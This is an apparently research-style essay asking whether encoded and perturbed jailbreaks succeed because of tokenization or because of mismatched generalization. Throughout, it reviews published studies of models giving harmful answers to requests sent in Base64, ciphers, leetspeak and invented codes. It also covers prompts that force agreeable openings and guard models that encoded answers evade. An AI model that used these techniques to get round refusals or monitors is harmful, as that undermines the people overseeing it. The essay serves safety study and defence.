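# Why Encoded and Perturbed Prompts Get Past Safety Training: Tokenization or Mismatched Generalization

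## How text reaches a model, and two explanations of the failure

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Some have refused a request in plain English but answered it when it was written in Base64 (a standard way of turning data into letters and digits), a cipher, leetspeak (digits and symbols in place of letters) or ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Models have also answered after someone sent a request repeatedly, with new random changes to its spelling and capitals each time, an attack called Best-of-N.

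There are two explanations for why encoded and perturbed prompts get past safety training. The first is that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) a language model reads, cuts altered text into unfamiliar pieces, and the model then fails to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, is that models understand more forms of writing than their safety training covered. A developer who accepts the first explanation would replace the tokenizer, while one who accepts the second would keep it and extend the safety training to more forms of writing.

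### Training, refusal and jailbreaks

In pretraining, a developer first trains a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. That text includes much besides ordinary prose, so the model picks up skills that nobody set out to teach. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) think large models probably learn Base64 this way.

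Safety training comes afterwards and uses fewer and less varied examples. It teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, usually through further training on human preferences and on feedback from other AI models. In one openly published recipe, for a model called Tülu 3, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the training data also include safe requests meant to stop the model from refusing too much.

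A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by sending a modified prompt P′. They don't score the answer's quality, but they do use a separate outcome, "unclear", for cases such as when the model doesn't understand P′ at all, which happens often with encoded prompts.

They traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses, mismatched generalization and what they call competing objectives. In the second, a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Encoding attacks are their main example of mismatched generalization, but a real attack prompt often exploits both weaknesses because it wraps the encoded text in instructions.

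### From letters to tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. Computers already store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and in UTF-8, the usual standard, each unaccented English letter takes one byte. A tokenizer groups these bytes into longer pieces. Language models still typically use a fixed tokenizer, according to *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026). The most common method is byte-pair encoding. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it for OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama family and early versions of Anthropic's Claude.

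Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Their sample corpus contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The procedure splits every word into single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. The first four rounds are shown below, without the end-of-word marker that they add and with ties going to the pair that comes first in the corpus. New tokens are numbered from 256 because the 256 possible bytes keep their own numbers.

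| Round | Pair joined | Times it occurs | New token | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 256 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 257 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 258 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 259 |

The tokenizer splits a new string into bytes, then applies the same merges in the same order. For example, "lowest" is not in the corpus. Its letters l, o, w, e, s, t become l, o, w, es, t, then l, o, w, est, then lo, w, est, and finally low, est. The model receives two numbers, 259 for "low" and 257 for "est", and looks up a learned list of values for each. The number 259 doesn't show that the piece starts with an l. The model has to learn that from context during training, if it learns it at all. Real vocabularies can be far bigger than this one. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

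If one letter is capitalised, as in "lowEst", the first two merges no longer apply because they need a lower-case e. The tokenizer then produces low, E, s, t, or 259, 69, 115, 116. Although a person barely notices the change, the model now gets four tokens instead of two, and only "low" is the same.

The string "lowest" can also be cut in other ways with this vocabulary. The first half can be low, or lo and w, or three single letters, and the second half also has three versions, which makes nine cuts in all. The tokenizer always produces low + est, which is the canonical tokenization. The other eight are non-canonical. Vieira and colleagues give an exact test. A token sequence δ is canonical if and only if τ(κ(δ)) = δ, where the function τ cuts a string into tokens and κ joins tokens back into a string. The sequence lo, w, est fails because joining it gives "lowest", which τ cuts into low,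 est. In GPT-2's real vocabulary, "the" is the single token 1169, but tokens 400 and 68 ("th" and "e") spell the same word.

The number of non-canonical ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with the text's length. None of them appear in training, however large the corpus, because the developer runs the same deterministic tokenizer over all the data, including the safety training examples.

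A byte-level model uses the bytes of the text instead of this vocabulary. It receives "lowest" as 108, 111, 119, 101, 115, 116, and "lowEst" differs only in the fourth number, which is 69 instead of 101. A string has only one sequence of bytes, so there are no alternative ways to split it.

A typical token covers about four bytes, according to *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), so a byte-level model must process roughly four times as many positions for the same text. Many designs therefore group neighbouring bytes into patches before the main part of the network, as *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) explains. Byte-level models used to perform worse than token-based ones, but *Back to Bytes* (2025) reports that recent work has closed much of the gap. In the experiments in *Byte Language Models*, byte-level models performed better than token-based models of the same size, but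 worse than token-based models trained with the same amount of computation.

### "cat" in Base64

Base64 encodes arbitrary data so that it can pass through systems that accept only plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard. The encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four six-bit values, and replaces each value with one character from a fixed list of 64.

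The letters of "cat" are bytes 99, 97 and 116, or 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100 in binary. Regrouping these 24 bits in sixes gives 011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100, which are the numbers 24, 54, 5 and 52. Those numbers correspond to Y, 2, F and 0 on the list. So the three bytes of "cat" become the four characters "Y2F0", and anyone can reverse the steps without a key.

Base64 encodes text in groups of six bits rather than letter by letter. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0", but adding a space in front shifts every bit by eight places, which changes the grouping and produces "IGNhdA==". A model that follows instructions in Base64 has therefore learned something fairly intricate.

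A byte-level model does not use a tokenizer, but it still receives Base64 text in encoded form. It reads "Y2F0", the Base64 encoding of "cat", as the bytes 89, 50, 70 and 48, none of which appear in "cat".

### The two explanations as testable claims

Both explanations are hard to disprove when stated loosely, but three measurements make them precise enough to test. Let r stand for a form of input, such as plain English, Base64 or random capitals.

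- A(r), ability: the share of harmless test questions in form r that the model answers correctly.
- H(r): the share of harmful requests in form r that it refuses.
- B(r): the share of matched harmless requests in form r that it refuses.

The harm gap is H(r) − B(r). A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one has a gap of 1, and a model whose refusals don't depend on whether a request is harmful has a gap of 0. Studies of encoding attacks have mostly reported results on harmful requests alone, a practice Zhang and colleagues criticise.

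The list has to include ability because a model that cannot read a form of text can look perfectly safe when prompted in it. Zhang and colleagues gave the small open model Mistral-7B requests in Unicode's mathematical bold letters. It refused all of them, harmful and harmless, and could decode neither kind. They count this as a decoding failure and leave the harm gap undefined, which seems right because there is no safety failure to explain until the model understands the request.

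*Mismatched generalization* means that A(r) stays high while the harm gap in form r falls well below the gap in plain English. The model can follow the request, but its refusals no longer track harm. Often it answers harmful and harmless requests alike, though a model that refuses both alike has also lost the distinction. If this explanation is right, adding examples in form r to the safety training should restore the gap without any change to the tokenizer.

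Those examples have to include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse everything in that format. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for screening prompts, describes training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same encodings, so that the classifier can't predict the label from the encoding alone.

Another prediction is that as models improve, A(r) will rise for more forms, and refusal can fail on each new one unless safety training keeps up. Wei and colleagues saw a case of this when GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity.

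A *tokenizer artifact* is a failure caused by how the tokenizer splits the text. If a failure is a tokenizer artifact, splitting the same string differently should change whether the model refuses it. The failure should also disappear in a model that reads bytes but is otherwise trained the same way.

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) provides some support for the prediction about cuts. It showed that a harmful request can get past refusal when its text is unchanged but cut into tokens in a non-canonical way.

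### Why both can be true

Mismatched generalization can also account for that result, which seems to support the tokenizer explanation. A non-canonical tokenization is a form of input that safety training never covers. If the model can still read it, we would expect high ability and poor refusal under mismatched generalization. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models trained to follow instructions keep most of their ability on such input.

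The two explanations partly answer different questions. Tokenization can explain why "lowEst", which looks ordinary to a person, reaches the model as an unusual sequence. Thin safety coverage explains why the model still understands the sequence but stops refusing, which tokenization does not. So for attacks that change the spelling slightly or split the text into different tokens, the tokenizer may produce the unfamiliar input, and the gap in safety coverage may let the attack succeed. Tokenization explains less about Base64, because the text is already unfamiliar before it is split into tokens.

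Familiar tokens do not guarantee a refusal either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes 647 harmful requests in ordinary English, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Requests appeared less harmful to the target model the more softly they were worded, and the softly worded ones were those it answered.

### What would separate them

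A clean test would cross the two repairs in four models trained on the same data, two with an ordinary tokenizer and two on bytes. Within each pair, one model would get safety training in plain English only, and the other would get safety training that also covers form r. The test would then measure the harm gap in form r, provided that all four models can read it.

| | Safety training in plain English only | Safety training also covers form r |
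|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenizer | Both explanations: small gap | Mismatched generalization: gap recovers. Tokenizer artifact: gap stays small |
| Raw bytes | Mismatched generalization: gap stays small. Tokenizer artifact: gap recovers | Both explanations: gap recovers |

The most informative cell is the byte-level model with plain-English safety training. The tokenizer caused the failure if this model refuses in form r with no change in the safety data, but not if it reads form r well and still fails to refuse. If byte-level input and wider safety training each restore refusal on their own, both explanations are right about that attack, because the tokenizer made the input strange and wider training would have prevented the failure anyway.

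*TokSuite* has the closest existing design. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, changing only the tokenizer; one of the models reads bytes. They then tested the models on about 5,000 questions with typing errors, look-alike letters and other realistic changes. The byte-level model was among the most robust. But these are pretrained models and the questions are harmless, so the study measures A(r) but not H(r) or B(r).

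*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) also found that a byte-level model kept more of its ability on altered text. On programming problems with altered prompts, a tokenizer-based model's score fell from 32.9 to 14.9, while a byte-level model's fell from 26.2 to 18.7. These scores don't measure refusal, and if mismatched generalization is right, a model that understands more altered text without more safety training to match has more ways to fail at refusing.

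For the comparison to be fair, the models have to be equally able. Bits per byte, the usual measure for comparing models with different tokenizers, can't establish that. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that it ranks some tokenizers above others even when the models have learned nothing, so accuracy on harmless questions in form r is the safer check. The comparison also needs a control that uses the same instructions around a plain-text request, because in tests by Zhang and colleagues the instructions caused most of the reduction in the harm gap on two of four models.

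Switching to bytes also doesn't entirely remove segmentation. Wang and colleagues found that a byte-level model gathers information at certain positions near the ends of word-like chunks, even in text without spaces, and so forms something like its own tokens. Odd spelling might disturb those units too. Such a failure would persist without a tokenizer, so it would not count as a tokenizer artifact under the definition used here.

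## Base64 and ciphers

Wei and colleagues argue that mismatched generalization arises because pretraining is broader than safety training. If only pretraining covered a form of writing, the model can interpret a harmful request in that form but has never been trained to refuse one.

Outsiders can't check that last step directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the safety data for these models. Wei and colleagues say the data likely contained nothing as unnatural as Base64 instructions, but they describe their confirmation as indirect. They could still test the argument's prediction that an encoded request should get harmful answers more often than the same request in plain English, and only from models able to decode it.

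### Competing objectives

Competing objectives, the other weakness Wei and colleagues identified, can make a model fail on text that looks ordinary. Suppose a user tells the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction is harmless, so instruction-following training favours obeying it, and a refusal almost never follows such an opening in the pretraining text. The model then continues with the answer.

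GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of plain-English requests that came with an instruction to begin the answer with words of agreement. When Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%. Rules against the usual wording of refusals produced a rate of 25%, and reversing those rules reduced it to zero. The prompts in each pair have much the same structure, so the content of the instructions probably made the difference. Wei and colleagues attribute this failure to the training objectives and don't expect larger models to remove it.

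### The Base64 results

The main test used 32 harmful requests. Sixteen came from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, and the researchers adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records people trying to provoke harmful answers. Examples like these had informed the companies' safety training, so any harmful answers are unlikely to be due to unfamiliar topics.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including one that left the request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in spring 2023. They labelled every reply by hand as a harmful answer on the topic, a refusal, or unclear. Many replies were encoded and contained mistakes, which would have made automatic labels unreliable. Each cell in the table below gives the shares of harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies, in that order.

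| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Request in Base64, answer wanted in Base64 | 0.34 / 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.56 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.91 |
| Request in Base64, ordinary answer | 0.09 / 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Plain request, answer wanted in Base64 | 0.06 / 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.91 |
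| Request in Base64, no instructions at all | 0.16 / 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 |

When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to 12. When they were in plain English, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude v1.3 gave none. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer in Base64, and 29 of its replies were unclear. It also failed on a harmless question in Base64, so it probably could not decode the requests.

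The pattern fits the prediction, but GPT-4 still refused 21 of the 32 encoded requests. Either its safety training carried over to Base64 to some extent, or it was reacting to the prompt's strange appearance. The data don't show which, because one harmless control question is too few to calculate a harm gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 17 requests in the version with an ordinary answer, although it apparently couldn't read them, so refusals alone may not show that safety training carried over.

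### What the encoded answer adds

The full attack encodes both the request and the answer. On GPT-4, encoding only the request produced 3 harmful answers and encoding only the answer produced 2, compared with 1 in plain English. The full attack produced 11, while about 4 would be expected if the two effects simply added up. On Claude v1.3, encoding only the request produced none, encoding only the answer produced 1, and encoding both produced 12.

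Most of the effect appears only when the prompt also asks for an encoded answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, though doing both works much better than doing either alone. The table hardly supports the ranking, since chance could easily produce differences as small as three against two on GPT-4 and none against one on Claude v1.3. The advantage of doing both is larger and harder to dismiss as chance.

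They again explain the pair by competing objectives. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the tokens it has already written influence whether it goes on to refuse. An instruction to answer in Base64 is harmless in itself, but once a model starts to follow it, its usual refusal wording no longer fits. Mismatched generalization could also explain this. The refusals in safety training are presumably in ordinary language, so a model may be as unpractised at writing refusals in Base64 as it is at recognising harmful requests in it.

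Another method in the study left the request in plain English, so the model had nothing to decode, and asked for the answer as a structured list in JSON, a common data format. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, the same share as with Base64, though Claude v1.3 did so for only 9%. Wei and colleagues treat demands about style as competing objectives but also list JSON output as an example of mismatched generalization, so the two failure modes overlap when an attack dictates the form of the answer.

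The table's best figures for isolating the coverage gap come from Base64 requests sent with no instructions, which scored 0.16 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for Claude v1.3. These amount to five requests and one request, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the full attack worked than of why it worked.

### The capability threshold

GPT-3.5 Turbo's unclear replies suggest that a model must be able to read a code before it matters whether its refusals extend to that code.

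The rate of harmful answers is *q* × *s*, where *q* is the share of requests that the model follows well enough to answer or refuse, and *s* is the share of those that it answers. ROT13 is a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 5 of 32 ROT13 requests (0.16), refused 7 and gave unclear replies to 20 (0.62). So *q* is 12/32 and *s* is 5/12, or about 0.42. For Base64, *q* is 1 and *s* is 0.34, which makes the harmful rate more than twice as high as for ROT13. GPT-4 was no better at refusing the ROT13 requests it understood, and its harmful rate was lower because it failed to understand most of them.

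The counts are small, and the model may have given some of the seven refusals without understanding the prompt, which would make *s* even higher. Still, the split implies that if a later model learned ROT13 and its safety training stayed the same, the harmful rate would rise from 0.16 towards 0.42. Wei and colleagues made the same point when they suggested that GPT-5 might follow instructions that GPT-4 could not.

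*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison, using the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its framework, CipherChat, explains a code to the model, shows it a few encoded examples of harmful exchanges, and then sends a request in the same code. People judged whether 50 replies per code were valid, meaning that they were natural and relevant. A refusal in clear language could count as valid. GPT-4 then graded the replies to the full set of 199 requests about crime. On that topic, its verdicts agreed with human ones about 96% of the time.

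| Form of the request (English) | Valid, GPT-3.5 | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with the harmful examples | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | 0% | 24% | – | – |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Caesar (letters moved three places) | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| ASCII (each character's code number) | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
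| "SelfCipher" (no real code) | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

In ASCII, 68.3% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the weaker GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 gave valid replies less than half the time. Dividing each figure by the model's share of valid replies gives a rough *s* of 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave more unsafe replies because it understood more requests, and there is no sign that it was more willing to answer those it understood.

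Much of the unsafe behavior in these tests depended on the harmful examples. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. The rate fell to 25.6% in Caesar and only to 39.7% in Morse code. The Caesar and Morse figures are much better evidence of a coverage gap than the rates measured with harmful examples, since GPT-4 produced almost no unsafe replies in plain English even with harmful examples.

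SelfCipher is the hardest result to explain by encoding, because every word of the prompt is in plain language and the tokenizer has nothing unusual to split. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in a cipher and that the conversation will use it, then gives harmful examples. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 70.9%, about as high as with the real codes. It fell to 1.0% when the researchers replaced the mention of a cipher with the word "English", and also when they made the examples harmless. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models have a secret cipher of their own. A simpler reading is that the role and the harmful examples together outweighed the training to refuse, which would put SelfCipher closer to competing objectives.

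Safety training doesn't always fail when a model can read a code, either. In the same study, Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of those replies were unsafe. Its refusals had carried over to ASCII, through either deliberate training or ordinary generalization.

By 2024 the strongest models could read some simple ciphers almost perfectly. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode harmless texts and scored the results from 0 to 1 on exactness and closeness. On Caesar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, GPT-4o 0.96, GPT-4o mini 0.66 and Mistral Large 0.07. On Atbash, Claude scored 0.96 and GPT-4o 0.39, so the capability needed to decode a text depends on the cipher, and one strong model may have it when another doesn't.

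Maskey and colleagues also compared harmful and harmless texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless Caesar texts exactly, but only 64% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o decoded 90% and 76%, respectively. The texts differ in more than their harmfulness, so part of the drop may have another cause. If the drop does come from safety training, that training affected how the models handle at least some encoded requests, contrary to the simplest version of mismatched generalization.

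### Codes that exist only in the prompt

Base64 and Caesar are common on the internet, so a developer could in principle add both to the safety examples, but could not do this in advance for a code invented for a single conversation. Yuan and colleagues tried random alphabets in 2023 and found that their models could not use them, even after more than ten examples. They concluded that models can only handle letter ciphers that appeared in pretraining. Maskey and colleagues drew a similar conclusion two years later from prompts with one example per cipher.

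In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) tried to teach models a randomly generated code and then sent a request written in it. Several Claude and GPT models learned such codes well enough to answer harmful requests. Within a model family, the more capable model generally had a higher peak attack success rate, and its other abilities were less impaired at that peak. Weaker models learned only easy codes or none at all.

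No safety dataset could list these codes in advance, and no tokenizer designer could have prepared for them, because there are 26! ways to rearrange the English alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶. Pretraining did not cover them either, which does not fit well with Wei and colleagues' original wording, where the failing input lies within the range of the pretraining data. Pretraining instead gives the model the general skill of learning a rule from examples. The definition in terms of ability and harm gap still applies, because the model can follow requests in the new form but refuses harmful ones less reliably than in ordinary text.

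Huang and colleagues compared invented codes with eleven published encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code. They counted a request as a success for the published encodings if any one of them worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published encodings succeeded for 20.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, while the invented codes succeeded for 86.3%. Developers may have trained their models on the published encodings by then, which could explain some of the gap. But the comparison is uneven, because the invented codes came with many worked examples and more attempts.

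They also propose a different cause, which they call computational overload. A model that receives a request in a new code has to translate it, think of an answer, translate the answer back, and judge whether the request is harmful, all with a limited amount of computation. As the code gets harder, translation uses more of that computation, and the model gets worse at judging harm, along with everything else. In support, they show that scores on a general knowledge test fall steadily as codes get harder. Refusals fall too, until the code becomes so hard that the model produces nonsense.

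Mismatched generalization predicts much the same curve, since harder codes are also further from anything in the safety data. The two accounts differ on whether decoding a request before judging it would fix the problem. If overload is the cause, this should restore the model's refusals without any new safety examples. If the cause is a gap in the safety data, the model may decode the request correctly and still answer it, unless the plain text it has just written triggers its ordinary refusals. Huang and colleagues did not run that comparison, though some developers have since trained models to reason about encoded requests. Overload is also a poor explanation for failures on codes a model reads easily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost no performance when decoding Caesar ciphers, so a failure to refuse there is unlikely to come from a lack of spare computation.

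### How much ability survives

The threshold describes whether a model can read a code at all. For the attacker, and for the definition of mismatched generalization, it also matters how *well* the model works once it is reading one. The jailbreak tax measures this. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that an attack destroys, counting only the questions that the model answers:

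tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under an attack loses a quarter of its accuracy, which is a tax of 25%. For harmless questions in form r, normal accuracy is the model's ability in plain English and accuracy under attack is A(r), so a low tax means the model keeps most of that ability in form r.

Early measurements found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers much worse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 attacks on a model without safety training, so willingness to answer could not affect the result, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the attacks that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to reduce answer quality. The effect was especially noticeable with unusual encodings. Earlier graders had missed it because many counted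 any reply without a refusal as a success, even a meaningless one.

Nikolić and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so they trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then attacked those refusals. The attacks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, and larger Llama models did not lose less than smaller ones. None of the eight attacks was a cipher, so the result provides little evidence about Base64. The closest to an encoding was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, and the largest losses came from attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

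In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 attacks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions from five test sets. For each attack, they kept the best result from ten ways of asking. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning setting at the maximum, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

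Decoding explains a good part of the difference. In transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.793 between how well a model decoded the attacks and how precisely it did the task. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not read at all. For attacks without a cipher, such as role play, the loss dropped sharply from Haiku 4.5 to the next model up and then stayed low, while for complex ciphers it shrank more gradually.

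The difference in attacks may help explain why Zhu and colleagues saw the tax fall as models became more capable and Nikolić and colleagues did not. A stronger model is better at undoing a cipher, but it has no special advantage when an attack has buried or distorted the question. This can't be the whole reason, because Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models lost less under attacks without ciphers. They tested only one company's models, and they assume that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones.

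Even models that decode well lose some accuracy. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on the test set that depends mostly on recall. Zhu and colleagues relate this to an earlier experiment by Guo, Sleight and Roger, in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it. A model that decodes the request and then thinks in plain English avoids that problem. Strong models therefore keep close to their normal ability across a growing range of codes, which meets the first half of the definition of mismatched generalization.

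### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues warn that models may be able to read many more forms of a prompt as they improve, because a capable model can handle combinations of forms. They call for safety-capability parity, meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model. This also applies to separate filters, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

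Huang and colleagues used invented codes to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without a second model that screened the conversation before and after each reply. Without the second model, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests.

| Guard model | Effect on attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
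| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |

The two weaker guards failed in the ways the argument predicts. GPT-4o mini missed most of the harmful exchanges, and Claude 3 Haiku blocked nearly everything, which protects the model only by making encoded conversation impossible. The guard with full parity, which was the same model as its target and could presumably read the same codes, left harmless requests alone but did little better than GPT-4o mini at stopping the attack. A guard must therefore recognise harm in the codes as well as read them, and it can have the same mismatch between these abilities as the model it monitors.

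Parity is also sometimes unnecessary. When Maskey and colleagues had GPT-4o decode harmful ciphers into plain English, checking the encoded input with Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, had almost no effect. Checking the output reduced the share of harmful instructions that came through with an exact decoding from 42% to 5%, and harmless texts were unaffected. The classifier didn't need to decipher anything because GPT-4o had already done so. An attacker can get around this check by asking for an encoded answer, as in the Base64 attack, and then the argument for parity applies again.

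### What tokenization could contribute to decoding

One comparison suggests that the tokenizer plays only a small part in the main results. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, which split each Base64 request into the same tokens for both models, but only GPT-4 could read the requests. With the Caesar cipher in CipherChat, valid replies rose from 0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 94% for GPT-4. Differences in tokenization can't explain either gap.

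The tokenizer could still affect how hard a code is to learn. If a token ends in the middle of one of Base64's four-character groups, the model has to combine information from two tokens to recover the letters. A letter cipher such as Caesar can turn "cat" into "fdw", and if the tokenizer joins any of those letters, the model has to work out the token's spelling before it can shift the letters back.

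Maskey and colleagues offer some evidence that tokenization makes ciphers harder to decode. None of their five models scored above 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, a simple code that writes each letter as a string of five As and Bs, so that "c" becomes AAABA. They attribute the failure to the cipher's rarity in pretraining text and to the number of tokens, which it multiplies by 7.93, but they did not test the two reasons separately. Morse code also writes letters with two symbols, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.98 on it, so rarity looks like the more important reason.

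Their test of re-tokenization, a defence that breaks tokens into smaller pieces, comes closer to isolating the tokenizer's effect. With the defence, GPT-4o's rate of exact decoding fell from 86% to 29% on harmless Morse texts, but only from 90% to 88% for Caesar. On a set of harmful replies in Morse, it decoded 90% exactly with the defence and 89% without it. The drop on the harmless Morse texts suggests that a model's ability to read a code can depend heavily on the usual tokenization, but if re-tokenization had made Morse unreadable, accuracy should have fallen on both sets. The harmful set consists of short, similar opening phrases, which may be easy to guess from fragments, so the test needs repeating on better-matched texts.

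Zhu and colleagues also found that the more tokens an attack added to a question, the more accuracy the models lost, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across all the attacks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. After they controlled for length, the probability a language model assigned to the text did not help predict the loss. This is slight evidence against the idea that unfamiliar pieces of text are what confuses the model. However, length is a poor measure of tokenization's effect, because elaborate attacks also need longer instructions.

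All of these effects concern A(r), not refusal. When a tokenizer splits encoded text awkwardly, the text becomes harder to read. This keeps some models below the threshold, where they understand too little to give many harmful answers. A tokenizer that made ciphers easier to read could therefore lead to more harmful answers.

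## Leetspeak and ASCII art

If unfamiliar tokens were enough to defeat refusal, leetspeak should be a strong attack. Its character swaps leave the text readable to a person but prevent the tokenizer from forming many of its usual tokens. The small vocabulary built earlier shows how much a swap can change the tokenization.

| Text | Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | low, est | 259, 257 |
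| l0west | l, 0, w, est | 108, 48, 119, 257 |
| l0w3st | l, 0, w, 3, s, t | 108, 48, 119, 51, 115, 116 |

Changing the o in "lowest" to a zero blocks two merges, so "low" splits into three tokens. Changing the e to a 3 also splits "est", so neither of the original tokens remains. A byte-level model's input would change less, because four of the six bytes in "l0w3st" are the same as in "lowest".

A tokenizer can also split a misspelt word into familiar tokens with the wrong meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. Adding an "e" makes it "youneg", which the tokenizer may split into "you" and "neg".

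Leetspeak rarely drew harmful answers in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3 of the 32 requests and refused 27. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 2 harmful answers, and Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests. Each model gave at most two more harmful answers than it did in plain English. All three models correctly answered a harmless question in leetspeak and gave few unclear replies, so they could probably read it.

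These figures come from older models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. They also don't show that leetspeak disguised requests less well than Base64. The leetspeak prompts didn't specify the form of the answer, and Base64 requests with an ordinary answer scored exactly the same as leetspeak on GPT-4 and Claude. The figures do rule out the strongest version of the tokenizer explanation, because GPT-4 refused most of the leetspeak requests even though leetspeak breaks up a large share of the words in a request.

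### How models read altered letters

One possible reason is that models repair altered words internally, early enough for the repaired meaning to trigger a refusal. The studies below use harmless tasks or measure only reading, so they don't test this directly, but they do show that models repair altered words.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of splitting text into single characters from that of adding noise. They gave models school mathematics problems in three forms: ordinary text, the same text with every character as its own token, and text with an invisible character inserted after each visible one. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the models, with Qwen3's extended reasoning turned off.

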